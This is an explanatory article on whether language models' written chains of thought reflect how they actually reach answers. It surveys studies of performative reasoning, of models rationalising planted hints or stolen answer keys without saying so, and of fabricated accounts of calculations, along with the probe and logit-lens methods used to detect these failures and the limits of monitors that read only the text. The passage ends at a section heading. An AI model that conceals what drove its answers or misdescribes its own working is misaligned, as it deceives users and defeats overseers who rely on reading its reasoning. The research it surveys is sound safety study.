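# Detecting and correcting fake reasoning in AI models with interpretability tools

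## What does it mean to appear to reason without reasoning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often write out several steps of reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, though it reads like a record of that process and readers tend to take it for one. The model may have settled on its answer before writing the first step, argued towards an answer that somebody planted in the question, or described a calculation that it never carried out. Interpretability research, which studies the numbers a model computes as it runs, has produced tools for detecting these cases, and some researchers have tried to use the same tools to correct them.

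### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, so nobody writes the rules behind those probabilities by hand. The strategies a model learns this way "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", as Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

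*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical chain of thought for finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to reach 30 cm. Writing these steps can help the model reach the answer, because it reads everything it has written so far when it produces the next token. Once it has written 13, it can use that number in the sum. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they reply, often in a thinking channel separate from the visible answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends treating this text more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a narrative of the model's reasoning.

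The rest of the computation isn't visible in the text. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for it, called activations. One list, the residual stream, runs through the whole stack and works like a running total. Each layer takes the total as input and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Anything the model has worked out must be in the activations or in the text, and much of it may never appear in the text.

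To find out what information a model's activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one fact from them. They collect activations from many runs, label each run with that fact, such as which of four options the model eventually chose, and fit the probe to predict the label. If the probe predicts well on runs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple program can read. Accurate prediction doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

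### Three failures, and two things they are not

In performative reasoning, the text reads as deliberation, but the model has settled on its answer before writing it. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) shows a model solving a programming problem about how often each letter occurs in a string. The model finds the method quickly, then keeps returning to whether the result could be negative, writing 9,883 characters in all. Another version of the model reached a correct program in 2,274 characters. Parekh and Goyal chose the pair for its contrast, so most cases will be milder.

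Rationalisation is a chain of thought that argues for an answer determined by something the chain of thought does not mention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In one case, which Barez and colleagues also describe, the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but internally it worked backwards from the suggested answer to produce an intermediate value of 0.8, the value needed to reach 4.

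The same research includes an example of fabricated working, in which a model describes a calculation it did not do. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, which responded to sums of the form "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. A news report on the research, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, describes another case, in which the model said it had used a calculator when it had guessed.

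A model can make a mistake without faking its reasoning. Suppose it had miscalculated the long side of the triangle as 16 cm and given a perimeter of 33 cm. The answer would be wrong, but the text would still be a fair account of how the model reached it, so a reader could find the bad step and fix it. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite case, chains of thought in which the model writes 16 for the long side and later adds 13 without mentioning the change. The answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different one.

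The three failures also don't amount to lying, if lying means saying something one believes is false in order to mislead. In the addition case, the model could have learned to describe addition from explanations people wrote and learned to add separately, with nothing in training to make the description match the method. For hidden influences, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that sentences appear in a chain of thought mostly because they help produce the answer, and that the model leaves out a hint because mentioning it doesn't help. The essay also allows that training could teach omission directly. Some model might still conceal an influence deliberately, but a missing sentence is weak evidence of that.

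A model may be able to reason even when its written reasoning plays no part in its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, but by a method it did not report. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) made models answer immediately, with no written steps, when the answer depended on a product such as 4,657 × 3,286. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded where most others failed. (This was easier than it sounds, because the task required only the remainder after dividing the product by four, which depends on the last two digits of each number.) Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) covers the separate dispute over whether models can reason at all. It traces the dispute from a critique by Apple researchers, who reported "complete accuracy collapse" on some puzzles, to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and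 an OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in May 2026. Such results settle a good deal about ability, but not whether any particular chain of thought describes the computation behind it.

### Three senses of faithfulness

Researchers use the word faithfulness for how well a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer, and they mean different things by it. Parekh and Goyal separate three questions:

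- Temporal faithfulness: does the model stop writing once its answer is recoverable, or carry on?
- Causal faithfulness: did the visible steps bring about the computation that produced the answer?
- Logical faithfulness: do the written premises entail the answer?

The triangle example shows that a chain of thought can be faithful in one sense but not in another. Suppose a model saw the 5-12-13 triangle so often in training that it has the perimeter as soon as it reads the question, but it writes out all the steps anyway. The text is logically faithful, since the steps entail 30, but it is not temporally faithful, because the model already answers 30 if we cut the chain off after the first line. To test whether the text is causally faithful, we can change the written 13 to 14 and let the model continue. If it now answers 31, the written steps affect the answer, and if it still answers 30,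 they don't. Parekh and Goyal point out that text can also be temporally faithful without being logically faithful, because a short but invalid proof may contain no text after the point where the model commits to its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the causal sense of faithfulness as a path of influence that must run from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, with no direct route from prompt to answer. The chain of thought must contain enough information to determine the answer, and it must also help produce it.

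A chain of thought can be correct at every step even if the model didn't use those steps to reach its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) shows this with a problem that has a starting point e₁, an intermediate result e₂ and a final result e₃. Checking whether the model's chain matches the correct one is a weak test, because a model that reached e₃ directly and wrote e₂ without using it would also pass. A stronger test replaces e₂ with a value that does not fit e₁, then checks whether the model's e₃ follows from the replacement. A model that passes the stronger test also passes the weaker one, but not the reverse.

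Whether reasoning comes before or after a conclusion is also an imperfect guide to what caused the conclusion. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defined post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that comes after the conclusion is already fixed, and noted that it may still be faithful. For example, a person who recalls an answer and then correctly explains the grounds for it hasn't misled anyone. Text that comes before the conclusion can also leave out what most influenced it.

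Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. They don't require it to list every internal computation, which would be impossible because a transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes information along many routes at once, and a sentence can follow only one. Much of the disagreement over the measurements is about which factors count as important.

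### What reading the text misses

In April 2025 Anthropic published the best-known test of whether models disclose what influenced them, adapting a method that Turpin and colleagues had introduced in 2023. The researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or made-up metadata containing an answer. After confirming that the models used the hints, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them. Claude mentioned them 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as an answer that the prompt said came from unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

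The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made models mention the hints more often, but only up to a point. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they said they were using the hints in under 2% of cases. When a hint pointed to fish as the answer to a medical question about what increases cancer risk, the model wrote a long argument for fish.

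These numbers are for two models from early 2025, on quiz questions easy enough that the models may not have needed to write anything down. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, several of them released in late 2025 and early 2026. A hint changed a model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size. It was only 35.5% when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, compared with 79.4% when the hint came from a stolen answer key.

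R1 was in this group too, and scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The effect of the scoring standard is a serious problem for the whole method. When Young rescored the same transcripts using keyword matching followed by a panel of three language models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A companion paper by Young (2026) concludes that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model. The percentages are best treated as rough estimates, especially when comparing studies. Even so, disclosure was not close to complete across all 12 models under any scoring procedure.

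It also matters whether one reads the model's thinking text or only its visible answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to check both texts for mentions of a misleading hint that the model had followed. In 55.4% of these cases, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither text mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any narrative has to compress what the network did. On multi-step questions, many of the chains that the hint test had flagged counted as faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. Giving the model more computation when it answers raised the rate at which it disclosed hints to as much as 90% in some settings. They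 also found hints that changed the answer through the written steps even though no step mentioned them. Their argument is a good objection to treating a disclosure rate as a general measure of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring to a reader who wants to know whether the model used the stolen answer key.

Models seem less likely to conceal their use of a hint when the hint takes work to decode. Dhoot and Hao tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, using 60 questions per model that the model could usually answer unaided. With simple hints, every model followed the hint without saying so more often than it chose the same wrong option when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. They then disguised the hint, for example by stating that the answer was the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. The rate at which models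 followed the hint without saying so dropped almost to the level without hints, and the models that used the disguised hint worked it out openly. This is encouraging for supervising models by reading their reasoning, since dangerous tasks are likely to be hard. But the experiment can't show whether a model ignored the hint or was unable to decode it, and models differ in what they can do without writing.

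All these studies plant something in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used ordinary comparison questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse, and looked for models that gave the same answer to both. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

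Across 15 leading models tested on 4,834 such pairs, the share of pairs showing this pattern ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. A pair counted only if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question, so the count would have missed weaker biases. Arcuschin and colleagues take seriously the alternative explanation that changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, and that the model might then genuinely reason from different facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes found traces of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began. The models date from around March 2025, when the first version of the paper appeared. A low rate for one of them does not guarantee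 a low rate for its successors, since some newer models in the study did worse than the ones they replaced.

Each of the two Gemini answers looks reasonable alone. The fault shows only when someone compares them, and in ordinary use nobody asks the question twice. People still rely on single chains of thought. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and judged that 217 had methods or safety arguments that depend on the text reflecting the model's actual computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. Cleverer questioning can expose some failures, for example by planting hints or reversing comparisons. Shortcuts like the one behind 36 + 59 are harder to expose, because the written account can be coherent, correct and consistent each time. Barez and colleagues list such shortcuts as detectable only by examining the model's internals.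 Performative reasoning is a similar case. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes could often recover a model's final answer well before a second language model could predict it from the written reasoning.

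## How can one tell when a model has already settled on its answer?

To find out when a model settled on its answer, researchers stop its chain of thought partway and either make it answer immediately or predict its answer from its activations. The reasoning is suspect if the activations reveal the answer well before the text does. An early answer isn't by itself a sign of fakery, since the model may already have written it in the chain of thought.

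*Reasoning Theater*, by Boppana and colleagues, makes that comparison in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, two large reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. It uses two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux spans 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve. Fixed options make scoring simple, because a method is right if it names the letter the model eventually chose, whether or not that letter is the correct answer.

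### Three readings of an unfinished chain of thought

In forced answering, the researcher cuts the chain of thought after some step, adds the marker that ends the model's thinking, and begins the answer so that the model only has to fill in a letter. The model's probabilities for A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to one, show which option it would pick at that point and how strongly it favors that option. Repeating this after every step produces a list of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls this list an answer trajectory. The method needs no training, but every cut requires an extra run of the model and puts it in an unusual situation, with its thinking broken off.

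A text monitor is a second language model that judges the first model's reasoning from its text alone. Boppana's team gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the text up to the cut, and asked which option the first model would choose. Their prompt told the monitor not to solve the question, not to treat discussion of an option as support for it, and to reply "N/A" when the text showed no leaning. Without these instructions, a capable monitor would work out the answer itself, and its score would measure its own knowledge. But the instructions also make the monitor cautious, so some of its delay in naming an answer comes from the prompt.

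The remaining measurement comes from a probe, but the usual design, a linear probe, worked poorly. A linear probe reads one token at a time and computes a weighted sum of its activations for each answer option. On MMLU, the best linear probe on R1 predicted the final answer 31.85% of the time, averaged over all positions in the chain of thought, compared with 25% for guessing. This is probably because a model doesn't encode its answer in every token's activations. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, many of them commas or fragments of words, so a probe that reads only one token will usually read one that doesn't encode the answer.

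An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token so far, then predicts the answer from a weighted combination of the tokens' activations. It was trained on reasoning chains cut off at random lengths, so it learned to work from incomplete ones. The best attention probe averaged 87.98%.

A more flexible probe might solve the question itself using information in the activations, instead of reading an answer the model has already settled on. As a check, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This check is weak because any probe, however powerful, would score near chance after training on labels that contain nothing useful for new questions. Forced answering is better evidence that the model had already settled on its answer, because it uses no trained probe and gave similar results.

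### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering both predicted the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. The text monitor was less accurate at first but later matched them. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy, and for R1 their accuracy rose roughly together.

Boppana's team summarised the difference as a performativity rate. They smoothed each method's accuracy curve, measured how steeply it rose in each 5% stretch of the chain, and averaged the difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's. Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 85% to 95% over a chain while the monitor's climbs from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, so the rate is 0.4. In this example, the new text greatly improves the monitor's predictions of an answer that the probe could already identify with 85% accuracy at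 the start.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is stark for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones. "Models perform on easy questions and reason on hard ones" is therefore a fair summary only of R1.

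The rate also misses a constant gap. It compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would produce a rate of zero. The team also trained its probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA, where they averaged 68% for R1 and only 51% for GPT-OSS. A probe that works badly on hard questions would make reasoning on them look more genuine than it is. Forced answering doesn't depend on that transfer, and its figures follow the same pattern, so the difference between MMLU and GPQA is probably real.

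Model size seems to matter in a similar way. The team repeated the MMLU analysis on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Average probe accuracy was 55% for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for the one with 32 billion, and 88% for R1 itself, which has 671 billion. Larger models know more facts, so they would plausibly have more answers ready at the start. But the trend is at best suggestive, because the small models were also trained differently, and most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed, possibly because the probes' training was unstable.

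In one example, a question asked R1 what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed steady.

The other question asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. The probe predicted B, which would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model's reasoning took the version number into account, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Boppana and colleagues present this as an example of genuine reasoning, and it appears to be one. It also shows that the method can mislead, because anyone who stopped the model at 90% would have recorded B as its settled answer shortly before it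 switched.

Moments like step 38 might help to separate real deliberation from performance. The team had the text monitor mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. In 215 of the 522 MMLU chains, the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. Such turns occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in those chains and 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

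The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The twofold difference is real, but much too small to justify that wording. R1 still wrote "wait" in chains where the probe's reading stayed steady, so the word alone is poor evidence of doubt.

The timing of reconsiderations relative to jumps in the probe's reading is even less clear. In R1's reasoning on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a jump as at other times, but this pattern was absent on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations seemed to come before the jumps. Changing the window or jump size changed the results substantially, and Boppana and colleagues concluded that there was no simple local relationship.

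### Where the commitment point falls

These curves show averages. Measuring how much of a single chain is performative requires a commitment point, the first step from which a probe or forced answering can recover the model's eventual answer. Researchers define this point in several ways, and the choice of definition affects the results.

Parekh and Goyal use forced answering at every step and define the commitment point as the first step that yields the correct answer. Formally, it is the smallest t for which F(x, y₁…yₜ) = a*, where F(x, y₁…yₜ) is the answer the model gives to question x when cut off after step t, and a* is the reference answer. This is easy to compute, but a model that settles on a wrong answer in its first sentence and never changes it has no commitment point. The definition also places the commitment point at step 2 if the model happens to give the correct answer there,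 even if its forced answers at steps 3 to 10 are all wrong.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, track the model's own final answer instead. They force the model to answer after every sentence, record its confidence, and place the commitment boundary at the sentence where confidence jumps most. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model tends to settle on its answer in one step. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model family. It often came after 13–23% of the chain for Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

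Scalena and colleagues present this as a disagreement with Boppana's team, who stress the difficulty of the problem. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of data. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the cases that make reasoning on MMLU look so performative. Among the remaining chains, those in which the model tried and discarded an intermediate answer were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final one. That fits the idea that harder problems lead to more real reasoning.

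They also tested whether text after the boundary still mattered by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text clearly matters less, but the answer is only mostly settled at the boundary, because changing half the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the model could draw on the intact earlier reasoning.

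The strictest definition comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, who gave a small Qwen model tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several lines and end with a yes-or-no verdict. At every token before the verdict they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where the probabilities are the model's own for continuing with each verdict. The model has committed at the first token where δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 (about 88% to 12%) and after which the favourite never changes. Commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict on average, in responses where the verdict appeared after roughly 37 to 54 tokens.

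This measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. In the one task where the model made mistakes, it committed to eight of its wrong answers an average of 19 tokens before giving them. The "never changes" condition can't be checked while the model is still writing, so researchers who want to stop generation early have to guess whether a reading will last.

Other results show that the timing varies too much for a single figure to describe how early models decide. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of questions, a forecasting model forced to answer immediately gave the same answer it usually reached after reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, when models were stopped after their first step, they had the answer to under 5% of the problems they eventually got right, and accuracy rose gradually from there.

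Forced answering can also distort what it measures. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's solutions to mathematics problems after 10% of the text, then compared forced answers with eight free continuations from the same point. On 70% of the problems, at least three-quarters of the free continuations reached the right answer, but forced answers were right on only 34% of the problems. When forced to give the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the model answered 50 instead of −50. When forced to give the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))) with f(x) = 2ˣ, it answered 4, an intermediate value, instead of 256.

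Wang and Zhu's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it, because a free continuation lets the model do all its remaining reasoning. A model that had only restated the question would pass the same test if it could solve the problem afterwards. The two arithmetic cases do show that a forced answer may be a half-finished result, and that a wrong forced answer doesn't prove the model has nothing better. Forced answering can also make a model seem more settled than it is. Scalena and colleagues note that the added prompt itself pushes the model to commit, perhaps to an answer it would have gone on questioning.

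### Reading the answer layer by layer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens, which requires neither an added prompt nor a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives a rough estimate of what the model would write next if the remaining layers added nothing. Li's team measured the probability of the correct answer's token at the end of each reasoning step and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3.

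They then compared this reading with the text. A step counts as "stated" once the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the chain so far. Agreement is the share of steps where the reading and the text match, and the timing gap is the number of steps by which the reading comes first. Take a chain of ten steps where the reading passes 0.3 at step 3 and stays there, and the text states the answer at step 9:

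| Steps | Logit lens | Text | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Not committed | Not stated | Yes |
| 3–8 | Committed | Not stated | No |
| 9–10 | Committed | Stated | Yes |

The two match on 4 steps out of 10, so agreement is 0.4, and the gap is 9 − 3 = 6 steps.

Li and colleagues sort the mismatches into five types:

- Premature convergence: the reading commits at least two steps before the text states the answer.
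- Hidden reasoning: the reading jumps between neighbouring steps with no matching change in the text. In one case it went from 0.12 to 0.67 while the model wrote only that it was substituting x = 3.
- Confabulated steps: the reading and the text disagree, and the reading moves by less than 0.02.
- Contradictory states: the reading is confident and the text disagrees with it, for example by endorsing option C when the reading gives 0.72 to B.
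- Silent error correction: a run of disagreement ends without the model acknowledging any change.

By these definitions, the delay in the ten-step example could count as all five types. The jump at step 3 is hidden reasoning, steps 4 to 8 are confabulated and (if the reading is high) contradictory, the whole delay is premature convergence, and its end at step 9 looks like a silent correction. The types also overlap in the data, where the scores for premature convergence and contradictory states had a correlation of 0.937 across about 12,000 chains. Li's team therefore treats the types as overlapping descriptions rather than five separate mechanisms.

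Mean agreement was 61.9% across seven reasoning tests and nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Agreement depended far more on the test than on the model. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of simple logic puzzles, but only 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which asks a model to find a path through a web of invented categories. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were confabulated steps, which Li's team describe as text the model writes after its commitment has stabilised.

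That description is stronger than the definition behind it. A step counts as confabulated if the reading and the text disagree and the reading barely moves. A reading that sits near zero after the text has already stated the answer also qualifies, and there the model shows no early commitment at all. This may be common. By the team's own estimate, 85.4% of confabulated steps come from chains where the reading did not run two or more steps ahead of the text. On one test, MMLU-Pro, the reading tended to come after the text. And all 5,880 mismatches from Gemma 3 27B landed in this category because that model compresses its output probabilities, which kept the other detectors from triggering. (Without Gemma the share is still 56.5%.)

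In a closer look at 1,704 confabulated steps, the average reading was 0.85 and the committed answer never changed, as the description implies. But these are a small part of more than 100,000 such steps. The 58.0% is best read as an upper limit on how much of the mismatch comes from text written after the model had committed to an answer.

Because the lens uses the correct answer's token, it also fails to detect when a model settles early on a wrong answer, as does Parekh and Goyal's definition. The label for the text has a similar problem, since a model that only lists the options may count as having stated the right one.

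### How well the checks hold up

Li and colleagues ran several experiments to find out whether the confabulated steps contribute to the answer. In the truncation test, they cut the chain at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same chain at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut it one or two steps away. They argue that cutting at a necessary step shouldn't improve accuracy.

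The choice of step weakens this argument. The researchers took the confabulated step in each chain where the correct answer's probability was highest, and a forced answer is likely to be right there whatever the step contributes. The benefit over nearby cuts also varied by task, from about 8 points on two logic and tracking tests to roughly zero on the mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond, where the model may still have been computing its answer.

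Donor corruption is a better test. The team replaced the text of a confabulated step with text of the same length from another problem's chain, and left the rest of the chain unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. So the confabulated steps do seem to matter less than others, but not much less, because a model can lose almost any one step and still answer correctly.

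The third experiment was meant to show that the lens reads something the model uses. The residual stream at any layer is a vector, and each token has a direction in the same space that raises its probability. Direction ablation subtracts the part of the vector that points towards the answer's token:

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Here h is the residual stream, d is the token's unit-length direction, and α is the strength. In one model's runs on ProsQA, this changed whether the answer was correct on 11 of 20 problems (55%).

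At α = 1 the formula removes the component exactly. The team also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. At 10, the formula replaces the component with one nine times as large pointing the other way. Some outputs at strengths 5 and 10 collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word, and a model that can no longer write sentences will get the question wrong. Even if the outputs stayed coherent, a changed answer wouldn't show that the model had chosen the word twenty steps earlier, because removing the direction for a word makes it hard to write that word.

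Li's team also tested whether readers could spot all this. Three language models labelled 300 cases, and their majority label matched the one from the activations only 24% of the time. The judges chose premature convergence in 82% of their labels, while the detectors mostly found confabulated steps. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that performative text fools readers. Premature convergence means that the model committed early, so the judges had noticed the main problem. The judges also gave each case one label, while the detectors labelled single steps, and according to the paper's appendix the judges saw summary signals from the detectors as well as the text. Boppana's monitor is a more direct test of what a reader of the text alone would miss.

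The paper claims that chains of thought are least faithful where they are most useful. Across 35 combinations of model and test, agreement had a correlation of −0.42 with the accuracy that the chain of thought added. Without ProsQA, one of the seven tests, the correlation is +0.09. Li and colleagues report this and argue that ProsQA is the clearest case of the trade-off, because models score near zero on it without reasoning and above 94% with it. But one test isn't enough to support a general claim.

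In one ProsQA chain, the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 80% from step 1, yet the model went on for more than 30 steps. Such an early answer is surprising if models can't solve these puzzles without writing out their reasoning. The first step may have been enough to solve the puzzle, or a high probability on the right word may not mean the model has settled on it.

### From readable to settled

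Another of Li's examples points towards the second explanation. A model looking for the minimum of an expression applied a standard inequality at step 2 and derived 16, but the lens gave that answer a probability of 0.00. At step 3 the model wrote that the minimum was therefore 16, and the probability rose to 1.00. The lens responded when the model put the answer into words, one step after the reasoning had happened.

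A probe that seems to read a model's final answer might only be detecting the name the model is about to write. A model weighing several candidates writes their names, and just before it writes each one, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using synthetic puzzles in which several candidates compete. They chose the position just before the model named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. There they trained two probes of identical design, one to predict the next name and one to predict the final answer.

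For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, and the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. Throughout the text, a probe for the final answer barely beat guessing until shortly before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens ahead to 86% one token ahead.

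Han and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using a probe that attends over the whole text so far, much like Boppana's. This time, the final answer was far easier to read than the next mention. The model, task and probe all changed at once, so they can't tell what reversed the earlier order. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the early readings on MMLU come only from words the model is about to write.

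An answer can also be available without being stable. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in successive versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. When asked for the sum immediately, two versions answered 98% and 99% of 100 problems correctly. When they had to answer after reading two-thirds of a worked solution, their accuracy fell to 17–22%. With the complete solution, it returned to 89–96%.

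If the commitment point were the first correct forced answer, it would come before the first word, and the whole chain would count as performative. Dalton instead counts a model as committed only from the point where every later forced answer is also correct. On a set of harder sums, at most 18.8% of chains had reached that point by the halfway mark, whichever version of the model wrote the chain and whichever version answered. The dip in accuracy mid-chain doesn't have to mean that the model lost the answer. When asked for the total halfway through a column of digits, the model may simply give a partial result, as in Wang and Zhu's examples. Either way, a correct early answer is weak evidence that the model has settled on it.

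Researchers may also be able to read a signal that the model doesn't act on. Dalton's probes could tell from the activations at the end of the question whether a column of the sum would receive a carried 1, with about 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. But when Dalton shifted the activations along the probe's direction to mimic a change in the carry, this affected the answer no more than shifts in random directions did. Zhang and colleagues could change δ by altering activations, but couldn't reliably change the verdict the model then wrote.

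Models may still settle on some answers early. The strongest evidence is the group of 215 MMLU chains where the probe started above 90% and stayed there throughout. A passing mention can't explain such a steady reading, and forced answers on MMLU also tended to be correct from the start. It is reasonable to conclude that when a large model answers recall questions, much of the chain of thought comes after the answer. The Python question showed that a single high reading midway through a hard problem doesn't justify the same conclusion.

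The evidence also comes almost entirely from questions with short, fixed answers, such as one of four letters, yes or no, or a number, so researchers can mark a probe's prediction or a forced answer right or wrong. Code is a partial exception, because Parekh and Goyal could force a program out of an unfinished chain and run it against test cases. Scalena and colleagues point out that longer work with tools may have no single final answer. A model that spends a day repairing a large program settles hundreds of small questions at different times, and a researcher would have to know which of them to test before looking for a commitment point.

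## Can a model's internals show that it is arguing towards an answer chosen in advance?

A model that settles on its answer early may be remembering a fact, or it may be rationalising an answer that came from elsewhere, such as a user's suggestion. Probes that predict the eventual answer can't distinguish these cases, because they only detect when the answer can be read from the model's activations. To find where the answer came from, researchers have traced individual computations inside a model and compared its activations on prompts with and without a deliberately added influence.

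### Tracing a calculation

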